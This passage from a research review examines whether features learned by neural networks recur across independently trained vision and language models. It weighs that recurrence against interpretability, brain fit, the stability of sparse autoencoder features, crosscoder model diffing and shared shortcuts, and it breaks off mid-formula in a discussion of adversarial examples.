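Mahner and colleagues asked online participants to label 1,059 representative dimensions. For each dimension, participants looked at the 64 photographs with the highest loadings, with at most one per kind of object, and judged whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither.

The majority label was "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions but only 4% of the most shared. For 80% of the most shared dimensions, the photographs had a concept in common, whether or not they also looked alike. Purely visual dimensions were about equally common at every level of recurrence.

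Individual participants agreed with the majority only about 65% of the time, so the labels are noisy. But a check without human raters gave a similar result. The researchers predicted each dimension's loadings from the objects' names, using either word embeddings (numerical representations of word meaning) or WordNet, the database behind ImageNet's categories. The predictions were more accurate for more widely shared dimensions, with rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.68. Predictions from image statistics such as brightness, edges and colour showed no such relationship.

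The second-to-last layer of a classifier feeds directly into the classification of the object, so conceptual dimensions are unsurprising there. Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at three earlier depths. Raters labelled only 3% of the dimensions near the input as purely conceptual, but shared dimensions there were still easier to interpret than unshared ones. The rank correlation between recurrence and interpretability was 0.46 in the earliest layers and 0.55 in the latest.

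The factorisation itself could cause part of the contrast, because a dimension that is mostly noise will neither recur nor make sense to raters. This probably isn't the main explanation, since about three quarters of the dimensions scored at least 0.75 when the researchers repeated the factorisation on the same model. Raters could also recognise a theme in about a fifth of the least shared dimensions, so the unshared ones were not all meaningless.

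### Does the design of the models explain recurrence?

If shared dimensions came from one popular architecture or training method, their recurrence would reflect that choice more than the world. Mahner and colleagues tested for this by comparing groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet photographs, architecture had no significant effect on a model's average recurrence. Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor the number of parameters predicted it (correlations of −0.04 and 0.08). Six models trained on ImageNet had about the same average recurrence as six trained on a much larger version of it.

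They conclude that no single design choice accounts for recurrence. This seems right for the whole collection, but some choices mattered within smaller groups. Among networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth and naming objects, the type of task explained about 60% of the variation in recurrence. Object and scene classification produced the most widely shared dimensions. In another group, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.106 for the same design trained on ImageNet. Some comparisons were also too small to rule out an effect. Across nine models trained with three different objectives, the objective explained an estimated 38% of the variation, but this wasn't statistically significant.

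A more basic problem is that a recurrence score depends on which models are compared. At least 64 of the 162 models had learned ImageNet's object categories. If many models have learned to separate the same categories, the dimensions that separate them will recur, and WordNet will predict those dimensions well. Mahner and colleagues recalculated the scores without models from the same architecture family, and the ranking stayed mostly the same, with a correlation of 0.83. But this control doesn't remove the effect of shared labels, because models from other families had often learned the same ones.

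### Comparisons with brains

Mahner and colleagues reasoned that if shared dimensions reflect the visual world, they should also appear in animals that evolved in it. They used recordings from two macaques that looked at the same photographs. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. For each model, they predicted the neural activity from its 50 dimensions. Models with higher average recurrence gave better predictions, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 models.

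They also found that models with higher recurrence predicted human judgements better, with a correlation of 0.76. The judgements came from about 4.6 million trials in which people saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out.

Correlations across models are hard to interpret because good and bad models differ in many ways. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids this problem. The researchers split each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, and the more shared half predicted the monkey recordings better. It also predicted 42% of the human choices, compared with 37% for the less shared half and 33% for guessing, so the less shared half still contained some information about how people see objects.

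Brains and models might simply agree on object categories, so Mahner and colleagues adjusted statistically for how strongly each model's dimensions grouped photographs by category. The correlation with the monkey recordings stayed at 0.76, while the correlation with human judgements fell to 0.58. The adjustment doesn't remove categories from the representations themselves. Mahner and colleagues also tried measuring recurrence within single categories, but 12 photographs were too few, and the scores were almost indistinguishable from chance.

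As a control, Mahner and colleagues gave random weights to 79 architectures and repeated the analysis. The average recurrence score among these untrained networks was 0.223, slightly higher than the 0.196 among trained models. But untrained networks scored only 0.047 when matched with trained models, close to the 0.030 for random noise, so the two groups shared different dimensions. Recurrence among untrained networks had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the monkey recordings (0.06). These results support the view that training produces more meaningful shared dimensions.

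The human judgements complicate this conclusion. Among untrained networks, recurrence correlated at 0.67 with accuracy in predicting people's odd-one-out choices, not far below the figure for trained models. The predictions themselves were poor, at 35% accuracy against 33% for guessing. Even so, random networks processing the same photographs can produce a correlation between recurrence and human judgement without learning.

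Chen and Bonner had already reported a similar pattern in human brains in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (2024). They examined over 200,000 principal components from networks that differed in random seed, architecture or task. A component's recurrence score measured how well a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict it. This is looser than one-to-one matching because a component counts as shared even if the other network spreads the same information over many units. The component's brain score measured how well it could be predicted from brain scans of eight people looking at the same 872 images.

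Most components scored near zero on both measures, and a small minority scored highly on both. Hardly any matched the brain without recurring in other networks. The pattern was similar for all three kinds of variation, and it held when Chen and Bonner corrected for unreliable scans and replaced the weighted sums with the best single match. They also confirmed in simulations that their method does not force the two scores to rise together. In untrained networks, shared components mostly reflected simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness, and they matched the brain much less closely.

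Chen and Bonner then reduced each trained network to its ten, or even five, most widely shared components. Its similarity to the visual cortex hardly changed and on average improved slightly. This result may understate the value of the discarded components, because the test used RSA, which depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, and shared components tend to be among those. Brain scans also average over many neurons, so they could miss fine details that a network and a brain have in common.

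### Are shared features more important to the models?

A feature could be easy to interpret and still matter little to the model that contains it. Two studies examined whether features that recur across models matter more, and reached apparently opposite results.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary for three vision models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images with text) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into strengths for the same 6,144 dictionary entries, and its own decoder, which turns those strengths back into activations. At each training step, a randomly chosen model encodes a batch of images, and all three decoders try to reconstruct their own model's activations from the result. An entry for dog faces, for example, has to work for all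 three models. Because the models share the same entries, researchers don't need to match features across models afterwards.

The dictionary explained between 59% and 77% of the variation in a model's activations when the same model had encoded the images, and between 25% and 45% when a different model had. Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each entry was active in all three models for the same part of an image. This count correlated with the entry's importance at 0.63, and at 0.89 among entries that were active together more than 1,000 times. Mahner and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relationship between recurrence and importance. The two studies measured both quantities differently:

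| | Thasarathan and colleagues | Mahner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 162 |
| Features | 6,144 entries, learned jointly | 50 dimensions per model, found separately |
| Measure of sharing | How often an entry is active in all the models at once | How closely a dimension matches its partners in other models |
| Measure of importance | The size of the entry's average contribution to the activations | How much worse the dimensions explain the model's similarities without this one |
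| Correlation | 0.63 | 0.01 over all dimensions, and typically 0.08 within a model |

The strong correlation in the dictionary study is partly a result of how often entries are active. Its measure of importance is

Energy(k) = ‖ z̄ₖ dₖ ‖²

where z̄ₖ is the average strength of entry k over all inputs and dₖ is its direction in the decoder. Suppose that one entry is active on 10% of inputs in each model and another on 1%, with the same strength whenever they are active, and that the three models agree only by chance. The frequent entry will be active in all three models on 0.1% of inputs, and the rare one on 0.0001%. The frequent entry also has ten times the average strength and therefore 100 times the energy. The count and the energy both favour the frequent entry, although the models don't really agree on either.

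Agreement in the dictionary study was well above chance. When one of the 100 most important entries was active in one model, it was active in all three roughly 50–80% of the time. But the training method also favours shared entries, because an entry that helps reconstruct three models reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single model. In the study with 50 dimensions, the factorisation had already reduced each model to its main structure, so few of the dimensions could be trivial. I therefore don't think the results contradict each other. Widely shared dictionary entries account for much of the activity in these three models, but among a model's main dimensions, the shared ones aren't more important than the rest.

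Neither measure shows that a model uses its shared features, but *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* showed this for language models by disabling neurons. Disabling shared neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. To show that shared neurons matter more than others, researchers need to compare this effect with that of disabling the same number of equally active unshared neurons. The study also found that shared neurons appeared early in training and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and that over 80% of them were still shared at later stages.

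The joint dictionary also contained entries active only in DINOv2. Some responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, others to sloping ground or the top face of a box. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learns such geometry because its training rewards consistent representations of different views of the same image. Although unshared, these entries are easy to interpret and seem to track real properties of a scene.

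### Which features do language models share?

Individual neurons rarely recur across independently trained language models. Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs in all five models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a small number of families.

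Some of the shared neurons regulate the model's own processing. They switch off attention heads, the components that move information between words, or change the confidence of its next-word predictions. These neurons are meaningful to anyone studying how the model works, but switching off an attention head doesn't correspond to any variable in the world that the text describes. A neuron can therefore be easy to interpret without tracking anything in that world.

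The low share of recurring neurons is partly due to comparing single neurons instead of SAE features. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. For each feature an SAE found in Pythia, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the most similar activations. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.681, compared with 0.291 for single neurons. The best match among random features with the same sparsity averaged less than 0.2.

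Wang and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining disagreement came from the architecture. Retraining only the SAE on the same Pythia model gave an average correlation of 0.806, which is 0.194 below a perfect match. Comparing Pythia with a copy trained from another seed gave 0.725. Comparing Pythia with Mamba lowered the correlation by only a further 0.044. Changing the architecture made little difference, although both models were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

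Simple features matched best. Those with correlations close to 1 usually responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a particular word. More complex features often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues explain that two features can respond to the same theme but react most strongly to different examples, which lowers the correlation. Features whose best match was below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable to both the researchers and a language model that rated them.

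In both language and vision models, the features that fail to recur are usually hard to interpret. The most reliably shared features were broad concepts in the vision study, but in the language models they were often details of the text. The methods explain some of this difference, since the vision study's 50 dimensions per model can capture only broad patterns, while an SAE with 24,576 entries per layer has room for individual words. A strict threshold for recurrence in language models would keep a comma feature but might reject a feature for a complex idea that both models represent.

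Wang and colleagues went beyond matching features for one ability, continuing a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Mr Brown" and later "Mr", a model can predict "Brown" by looking up what followed "Mr" before. They replaced activations inside Mamba with those from altered texts and showed that it stores a word together with its predecessor and retrieves the pair later. Transformers use essentially the same method, but with attention heads instead of Mamba's running summary. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations because it shows that both architectures use similar information to do the same task.

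Matching single features also reveals little about how they are arranged. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired SAE features whose activations correlated, then compared the geometry of their directions. For middle layers of two Gemma models, a score that allows for linear transformations was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA, which compares distances between features, gave only 0.195, though this was still far above the random level.

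Groups of related features were often arranged similarly in different models. In two Pythia models of different sizes, 24 features for emotions had a similarity score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. Features for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39 against 0.17, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had kept only about 10–30% of the feature pairs, removing those that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces and those without a keyword in common. The scores therefore apply to a selected group of interpretable, matching features. Lan and colleagues do not claim that these are the "true features" of language.

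### Why interpretability and brain fit are not enough

Raters can find a dimension interpretable even when it is unclear which property it tracks. In the vision study, one dimension's top photographs showed trees, flowers, fruit and other plants, mostly green, and all ten raters decided that the photographs shared both a concept and a look. Its recurrence score was 0.29, above the average. But the ratings don't show whether the dimension tracks plants, the colour green or the combination. A dimension for cows on grass would also pass the rating test easily. To find out what the plant dimension tracks, researchers would have to show the models green cars and red autumn leaves.

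The choice of models and images makes shared features look more human than they might otherwise. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models suit tasks that people find useful and that their photographs show everyday objects. When they repeated the recurrence analysis with objects in cluttered rooms, seen from unusual angles, the models ranked similarly (correlation 0.81). The result is therefore less likely to depend on tidy photographs of centred objects, but the repeat analysis didn't include images that matter little to people, such as microscope slides.

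Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgements of similarity. Recurrence rose in eight of the nine, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average, and the models also predicted the monkey recordings better. They take this as support for the idea that shared dimensions reflect structure that biological vision also captures. But the training rewarded agreement with people rather than accuracy about the world. If the other models in the collection had learned human categories from their labels and captions, this training would bring a model closer to those models whether or not the categories match the world's causal structure.

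Brains can also share biases with models. People and monkeys see objects in their usual surroundings, and a brain may benefit from associating cows with grass as much as a classifier does. Preliminary results from Chen and Bonner reduce the concern that shared dimensions come from one collection of photographs. Chen and Bonner compared four networks of the same design trained on objects, complex scenes, faces or places. The networks still shared some dimensions, and these again matched the brain best. But this test would not rule out correlations that are common in all natural images.

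Chen and Bonner suggest two reasons why networks and brains converge. Both may recover the causes of an image, such as objects, materials and lighting, or both may find an efficient way to encode the statistics of natural images. An efficient code could include any sufficiently common pattern, causal or not. Either process could produce features that are shared, easy to interpret and similar to activity in the brain, so we can't tell from these measurements which process produced them.

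## What is lost if features found in only one model are discarded?

The proposal also treats a feature's failure to recur in another model as evidence that it is an artefact. But the other model may have the feature even when no match is found, because the measuring tool may divide up its activations differently. Comparing the dictionaries of two SAEs does not distinguish this case from one where the other model lacks the feature.

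When two SAEs are trained on the same model, any feature that appears in only one dictionary is missing from the other because of the SAEs, not because of a difference between models.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test with SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each dictionary entry has an encoder direction, which detects the feature, and a decoder direction, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched entries one to one by each kind of direction, and called an entry shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30% of entries were shared between SAEs with 131,000 entries on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 entries on the much smaller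 Pythia 160M. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no partner in any of the other eight.

Some orphans, the features without a close match in another run, are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it would be active, compared with an average of 0.72. Its nearest available partner in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

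The amount of overlap depends heavily on the SAE's settings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) retrained SAEs on the vectors that a Gemini model produces for whole texts. The share of entries with a match across seeds was 91.8% for SAEs with 512 entries, 87.0% for those with 4,096 and 54.5% for those with 32,768.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the dictionary at 8,192 entries and varied how many could be active at once. With 64 active entries, 64% of the dictionary recurred in both dictionaries trained from other seeds, compared with only 3.4% with 256 active entries. Most entries in this second dictionary were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest recurred. Discarding unmatched features would therefore keep most of the first dictionary and almost none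 of the second, although both describe the same layer of the same model.

Peng and colleagues offer an explanation in which unmatched dictionary entries can still be real features. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, using only a few for each input. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold the whole set still recovers the most common features, and that larger dictionaries recover more. The guarantee covers a feature only if it is common compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary, so two runs may find different rare features.

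Their measurements fit this account. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, and in the bigger dictionaries the common entries were much more likely to persist. A feature for an obscure fact is therefore likely to be lost. For example, Peng and colleagues found an entry for milkvetch, a group of plants, in dictionaries of 131,072 entries, and a small dictionary could easily lack one.

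Common features can also disappear and come back. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 entries, one entry was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab" and on nearly all other tested words beginning with "a". With 2,048 entries, the closest equivalent was active on only 24% of the "ab" words, because a separate entry now covered "ab". With 131,072 entries, the figure rose to 95%. The general feature would therefore look like an artefact if the small dictionary were compared with the middle one, but not if it were compared with the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more entries at once.

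### How often a feature reappears

A comparison of two runs gives each feature only a yes or a no. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replaced this with a probability. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order and a different random initialisation each time. Each SAE had 16,384 entries, of which 64 could be active at once. They then chose one SAE as the anchor and counted, for each of its entries i, how many of the other 95 contained an entry whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If that count is Xᵢ, the estimated reappearance probability is

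p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95.

Gerasimov and colleagues called an entry stable if it was found in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs (an estimate of at least 0.95) and unstable if it was found in no more than four (at most 0.05). The average estimate was about 0.75. Roughly half of the entries were stable and a tenth were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%. An older type of SAE, which penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active entries, had almost no unstable entries, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

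Unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to the surface form of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable entries and 11% of those of stable entries, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable entry responded to words that start with "wr", and a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

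Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the entries mattered by removing random sets of them from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable entries for every stable one to compensate for the unstable entries' lower activity. Removing unstable entries still barely affected the quality of the reconstruction, and it did little harm to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Removing stable entries did far more damage.

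These results are the best evidence for discarding features that don't recur, since most of those discarded here would be word fragments with little influence. A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues also supports this. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, they found almost no stable entries, although automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well. That the network had learned nothing could therefore be seen from the lack of recurrence but not from the description scores. But an average over ordinary text understates the importance of rare features. If a feature matters only for a fact that comes up once in ten million words, removing it will hardly change the average loss, however important it is when the fact does come up.

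### Different axes in the same plane

An unstable entry can also be one of several equally good ways to describe something that every run finds. Suppose that a model represents hue as an angle in a two-dimensional plane, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. One SAE learns these three directions. Another learns yellow at 60°, cyan at 180° and magenta at 300°. Each dictionary can reproduce every hue exactly with at most two active entries. Orange, at 30°, is

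1.15 × red + 0.58 × green, or 1.15 × yellow + 0.58 × magenta.

The two dictionaries give equally sparse descriptions with coefficients of the same size, so training favours neither. Each entry in one dictionary is 60° from its nearest neighbour in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no entry counts as recurring at a threshold of 0.7. Yet all six entries track a real property of the image, and both dictionaries span the same plane.

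Gerasimov and colleagues tested for this by comparing whole sets of unstable entries. They found the directions that best summarised the unstable entries from one seed, then measured how much of the unstable entries from another seed lay in the space those directions span. That space contained nearly as much of the second seed's entries as of the first's. However, this overlap is much less specific than a shared plane, because the spaces are large. By one measure, the unstable entries occupied the equivalent of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable entries.

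They also built an artificial case in which they knew the true features. Of its 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the space they occupied was more similar across seeds than expected by chance. A recurrence test would have rejected most of these 20 features, even though all of them were real.

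This shows that ambiguity within a shared space is enough to produce unstable features, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it produces all of them. A result from Lim and colleagues suggests that the explanation is more complicated. They expected entries with many close neighbours in their own dictionary to be unstable, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose directions, but these entries recurred more often than isolated ones. Matched entries were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches were not just accidental neighbours.

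### Features that one model really has alone

Comparisons between different models reflect both the effects of the tool and real differences between the models. Peng and colleagues matched dictionaries of 131,072 entries for Gemini and for Nemotron, another model that turns texts into vectors. About 8% of the entries had a partner whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more, and about 21% had one at 0.5 or more. Nearly half of the entries can fail to match even between two dictionaries for Gemini alone, each a quarter of that size, so the unmatched entries should not be dismissed as artefacts.

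Some differences are real, however. In the dictionary that Thasarathan and colleagues trained jointly on three vision models, they looked for entries that were active mainly in one. Let pᵢ be the share of an entry's activations that occur in model i. The entry's firing entropy is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3.

An entry's score is 1 if it is active equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 entries scored close to 1, a second group clustered around 0.6, and few scored below 0.2. Those few included DINOv2's entries for vanishing points and other geometric features, for scenes viewed at an angle from the left or right, and for objects at varying depths. The other two models were trained on labels and captions, which put less pressure on them to represent depth.

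To compare language models, researchers often use a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that gives each dictionary entry one direction in each of two models. If an entry's direction has zero length in one model, only the other model uses it. As with the joint dictionary for vision models, training favours shared entries, so Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found an entry for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. Changing the strength of the Qwen entry raised or lowered censorship on sensitive topics. In a second pair of models, an entry specific to GPT-OSS-20B controlled whether that model refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

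Calling these features artefacts would be partly right, since they probably reflect how companies trained the models more than the causal structure of the world. But the models use them, and anyone checking a new model for faults would want to know about them. A fault found in only one model may well come from a feature that no other model has.

Requiring agreement can also discard features that support newly learned abilities. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared versions of Pythia-1B saved after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. They estimated how much switching off each feature would harm the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, and what share of the total effect came from each version. For a feature that detects prepositions, 99% came from the last version. A test that required all three versions to agree would discard this feature,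 even though the fully trained model relies on it.

A model may gain an ability without gaining a new feature. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the base models they came from. They added a few directions to the base model's activations, each inducing one kind of reasoning step, and used the reasoning model to determine when to apply them. This recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the two models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but only 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation adds new ones. Discarding unshared features would therefore remove what imitation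 adds, and a search for unshared features could miss what reinforcement learning changes.

### Differences that the comparison creates

Some apparent differences between models are not real. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version trained for chat. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 entries that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were not specific to it.

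The fault lay in the penalty that keeps the entries sparse. For an entry with strength f, the penalty is

f × (length of its base direction + length of its chat direction).

If a feature is present but weaker in the base model, shrinking its base direction to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The entry then looks exclusive to the chat model. The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two entries, each of which looks exclusive to one model. The penalty does not discourage this, because a shared entry with two directions of length 1 adds 2f to the penalty, and so does a pair of entries with one direction of length 1 each.

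To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only entry could help explain the base model's activations. They also trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active entries instead of penalising their size, which largely solved the problem. Its chat-only entries responded to things like harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

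Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 entries that this crosscoder ranked as most specific to chat, added them to the base model's activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first few tokens of a reply, the more specific half of the entries closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the less specific half closed 6%. The differences were therefore real, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a given feature was new or was an old one that had begun to respond to different inputs.

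Other methods have since improved the search. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its method, which targets narrow fine-tuning, found features with a confirmed effect on behaviour in all ten test models, while rival methods based on SAEs succeeded in four to six. In artificial data with known concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method, which reserves entries for each model, recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but generally also produced more false alarms, some of them shared concepts. They accept the extra false alarms because missing a feature harms an audit more than flagging one too many.

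### When absence counts against a feature

How much a missing match matters depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let m be the probability that another model learns the feature if it is real, and a the probability that it learns the feature if it is an artefact. Let t be the probability that the tool finds the feature in a model that has it. Failing to find the feature in one other model then multiplies the odds that it is real by

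(1 − mt) / (1 − at).

The reappearance probability in the feature's own model gives a rough estimate of t. The table assumes that a is 5%.

| Chance that another model learns the feature if it is real (m) | Chance that the tool finds it (t) | Absence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.15 |
| 90% | 25% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 95% | 0.85 |

A feature's absence from other models is useful evidence only in the first row. In the second row, the tool is as unreliable as it was for the 20 features in one plane. The third row could describe a rare fact, or depth in a model that learned from captions.

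Researchers can estimate t by retraining the SAE a few times on the original model. Lim and colleagues could also predict fairly well from a single run which entries would recur. m is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the other model had the data and capacity to learn the feature, and whether its training favored learning it.

Searching without a dictionary also helps. If a probe trained on SigLIP's activations can recover the depth of a scene, the activations contain that information and the joint dictionary missed it. If good probes fail at every layer, SigLIP probably lacks the feature. Its absence would be evidence against DINOv2's depth entries only if representing depth would have helped with SigLIP's training task.

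## Which artefacts do all the models share, and what exposes them?

A feature that recurs across models can also be an artefact, because an artefact recurs in every model that shares its cause, and only varying that cause exposes it. Researchers have documented shared artefacts that come from training data, the symmetry of a task, interpretation tools and inputs outside the models' range, and each kind needs its own test.

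### Shortcuts that most networks prefer

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) documents shortcuts in many applications of neural networks. These would do little to undermine the agreement test if each network learned a different shortcut, because then none would recur across models. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks learn the same one.

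The training sets contained coloured versions of the simple dSprites shapes, with several cues that predicted the label equally well. For example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 only medium green ellipses and class 3 only large blue triangles. A network can classify these perfectly by size, shape or colour. To find out which cue it uses, the researcher tests it on a combination that never occurred in training, such as a small blue ellipse. A prediction of class 1 points to size, class 2 to shape and class 3 to colour.

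Scimeca and colleagues trained a simple feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, with ten random initialisations each. All three architectures relied mainly on colour. When colour defined the right answer on the recombined images, their accuracy was close to 100%. When another cue defined it, the feedforward network and the transformer scored about 33%, as a network that uses only colour would. The ResNet also used size, shape and orientation to some extent. A search for the cue shared by all thirty networks would therefore return colour, although the training data gave no reason to prefer it.

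Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to its simplicity. Far more settings of a network's weights implement simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes later evidence that even networks with random weights favour simple functions, because of activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If that is right, changing the seed or the training algorithm won't remove the preference. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) extends measurements of this bias from small networks to CLIP models and finds that its best strength varies between image tasks, so the bias isn't always a fault.

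The test can only recombine cues that researchers have labelled, so it can miss others. When Scimeca and colleagues repeated it with photographs of faces, the networks used ethnicity most, then gender, then age, but none of these cues fully explained their perfect accuracy on images like those in training. The researchers suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

### Training models to disagree

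Another approach trains a new network to do the same task while disagreeing with an existing network on unlabelled images, which requires no list. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give a medical example of why this might help in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Retraining from a new seed would probably produce another classifier that detects the drain.

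Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the new network to minimise

(loss on the labelled images) + α × (agreement on the unlabelled images),

where α sets how much disagreement matters. For cows and camels, the agreement on one unlabelled image is

A = −log[p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the existing and new networks. The bracketed term is the chance of getting two different animals when one answer is drawn at random from each network's probabilities.

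Suppose the existing network relies on the ground and gives a cow on a beach a 99% probability of being a camel. If the new network does the same, the bracket is about 0.02 and the penalty is 3.9. If the new network instead gives "cow" a probability of 90%, the bracket is 0.89 and the penalty is 0.11. The new network must still classify the labelled photographs correctly, so it can't contradict the old one everywhere. Relying on the animal's shape meets both requirements. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the best new network uses only shape in an idealised case where colour and shape each determine the label, the existing network uses only colour, and the unlabelled data evenly cover the combinations missing from training.

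In their experiments, they kept whichever of the two networks did better on validation data. The unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images.

| Training data | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour also gives the label | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digits joined to pictures of clothes, both predictive | 52.9% | 94.8% |
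| Digits joined to photographs of vehicles, both predictive | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Cancer images from several hospitals | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Product pictures and clip art, tested on photographs | 50.4% | 51.1% |

In the first three rows, the easier cue stops working at test time, and ordinary networks do little better than guess. The last row shows hardly any gain.

The method depends heavily on which unlabelled images are used. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the unlabelled vehicles with animals and other objects, accuracy in the third row fell to 58.0%. They also warn that if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the labelled ones, the new network can keep the old shortcut on the labelled images and reverse its answers on the rest.

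Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree about everything but use the same feature. Their method therefore minimises the mutual information between the classifiers' answers to make them statistically independent. If the unlabelled photographs show each animal equally often on grass and on sand, a ground detector and an animal detector will agree half the time, and neither answer will help predict the other. A ground detector and its opposite never agree, but each answer determines the other, so this pair gets the worst possible score.

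Success at this stage shows that the training data support more than one rule, but not which rule is right. To decide, Lee and colleagues use labels for a few of the images on which the answers differ most. In tests where a shortcut predicted the training labels perfectly, four such labels gave better results than two other methods achieved with 128. This is a problem for using recurrence as a test, because the better feature may be the one that only the deliberately different network relies on.

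### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Alterations designed to fool one network often fool others with different architectures and training samples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the networks learning the same predictive but fragile features.

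For a task with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. The feature is robust if the average of

min over δ of y·f(x + δ)

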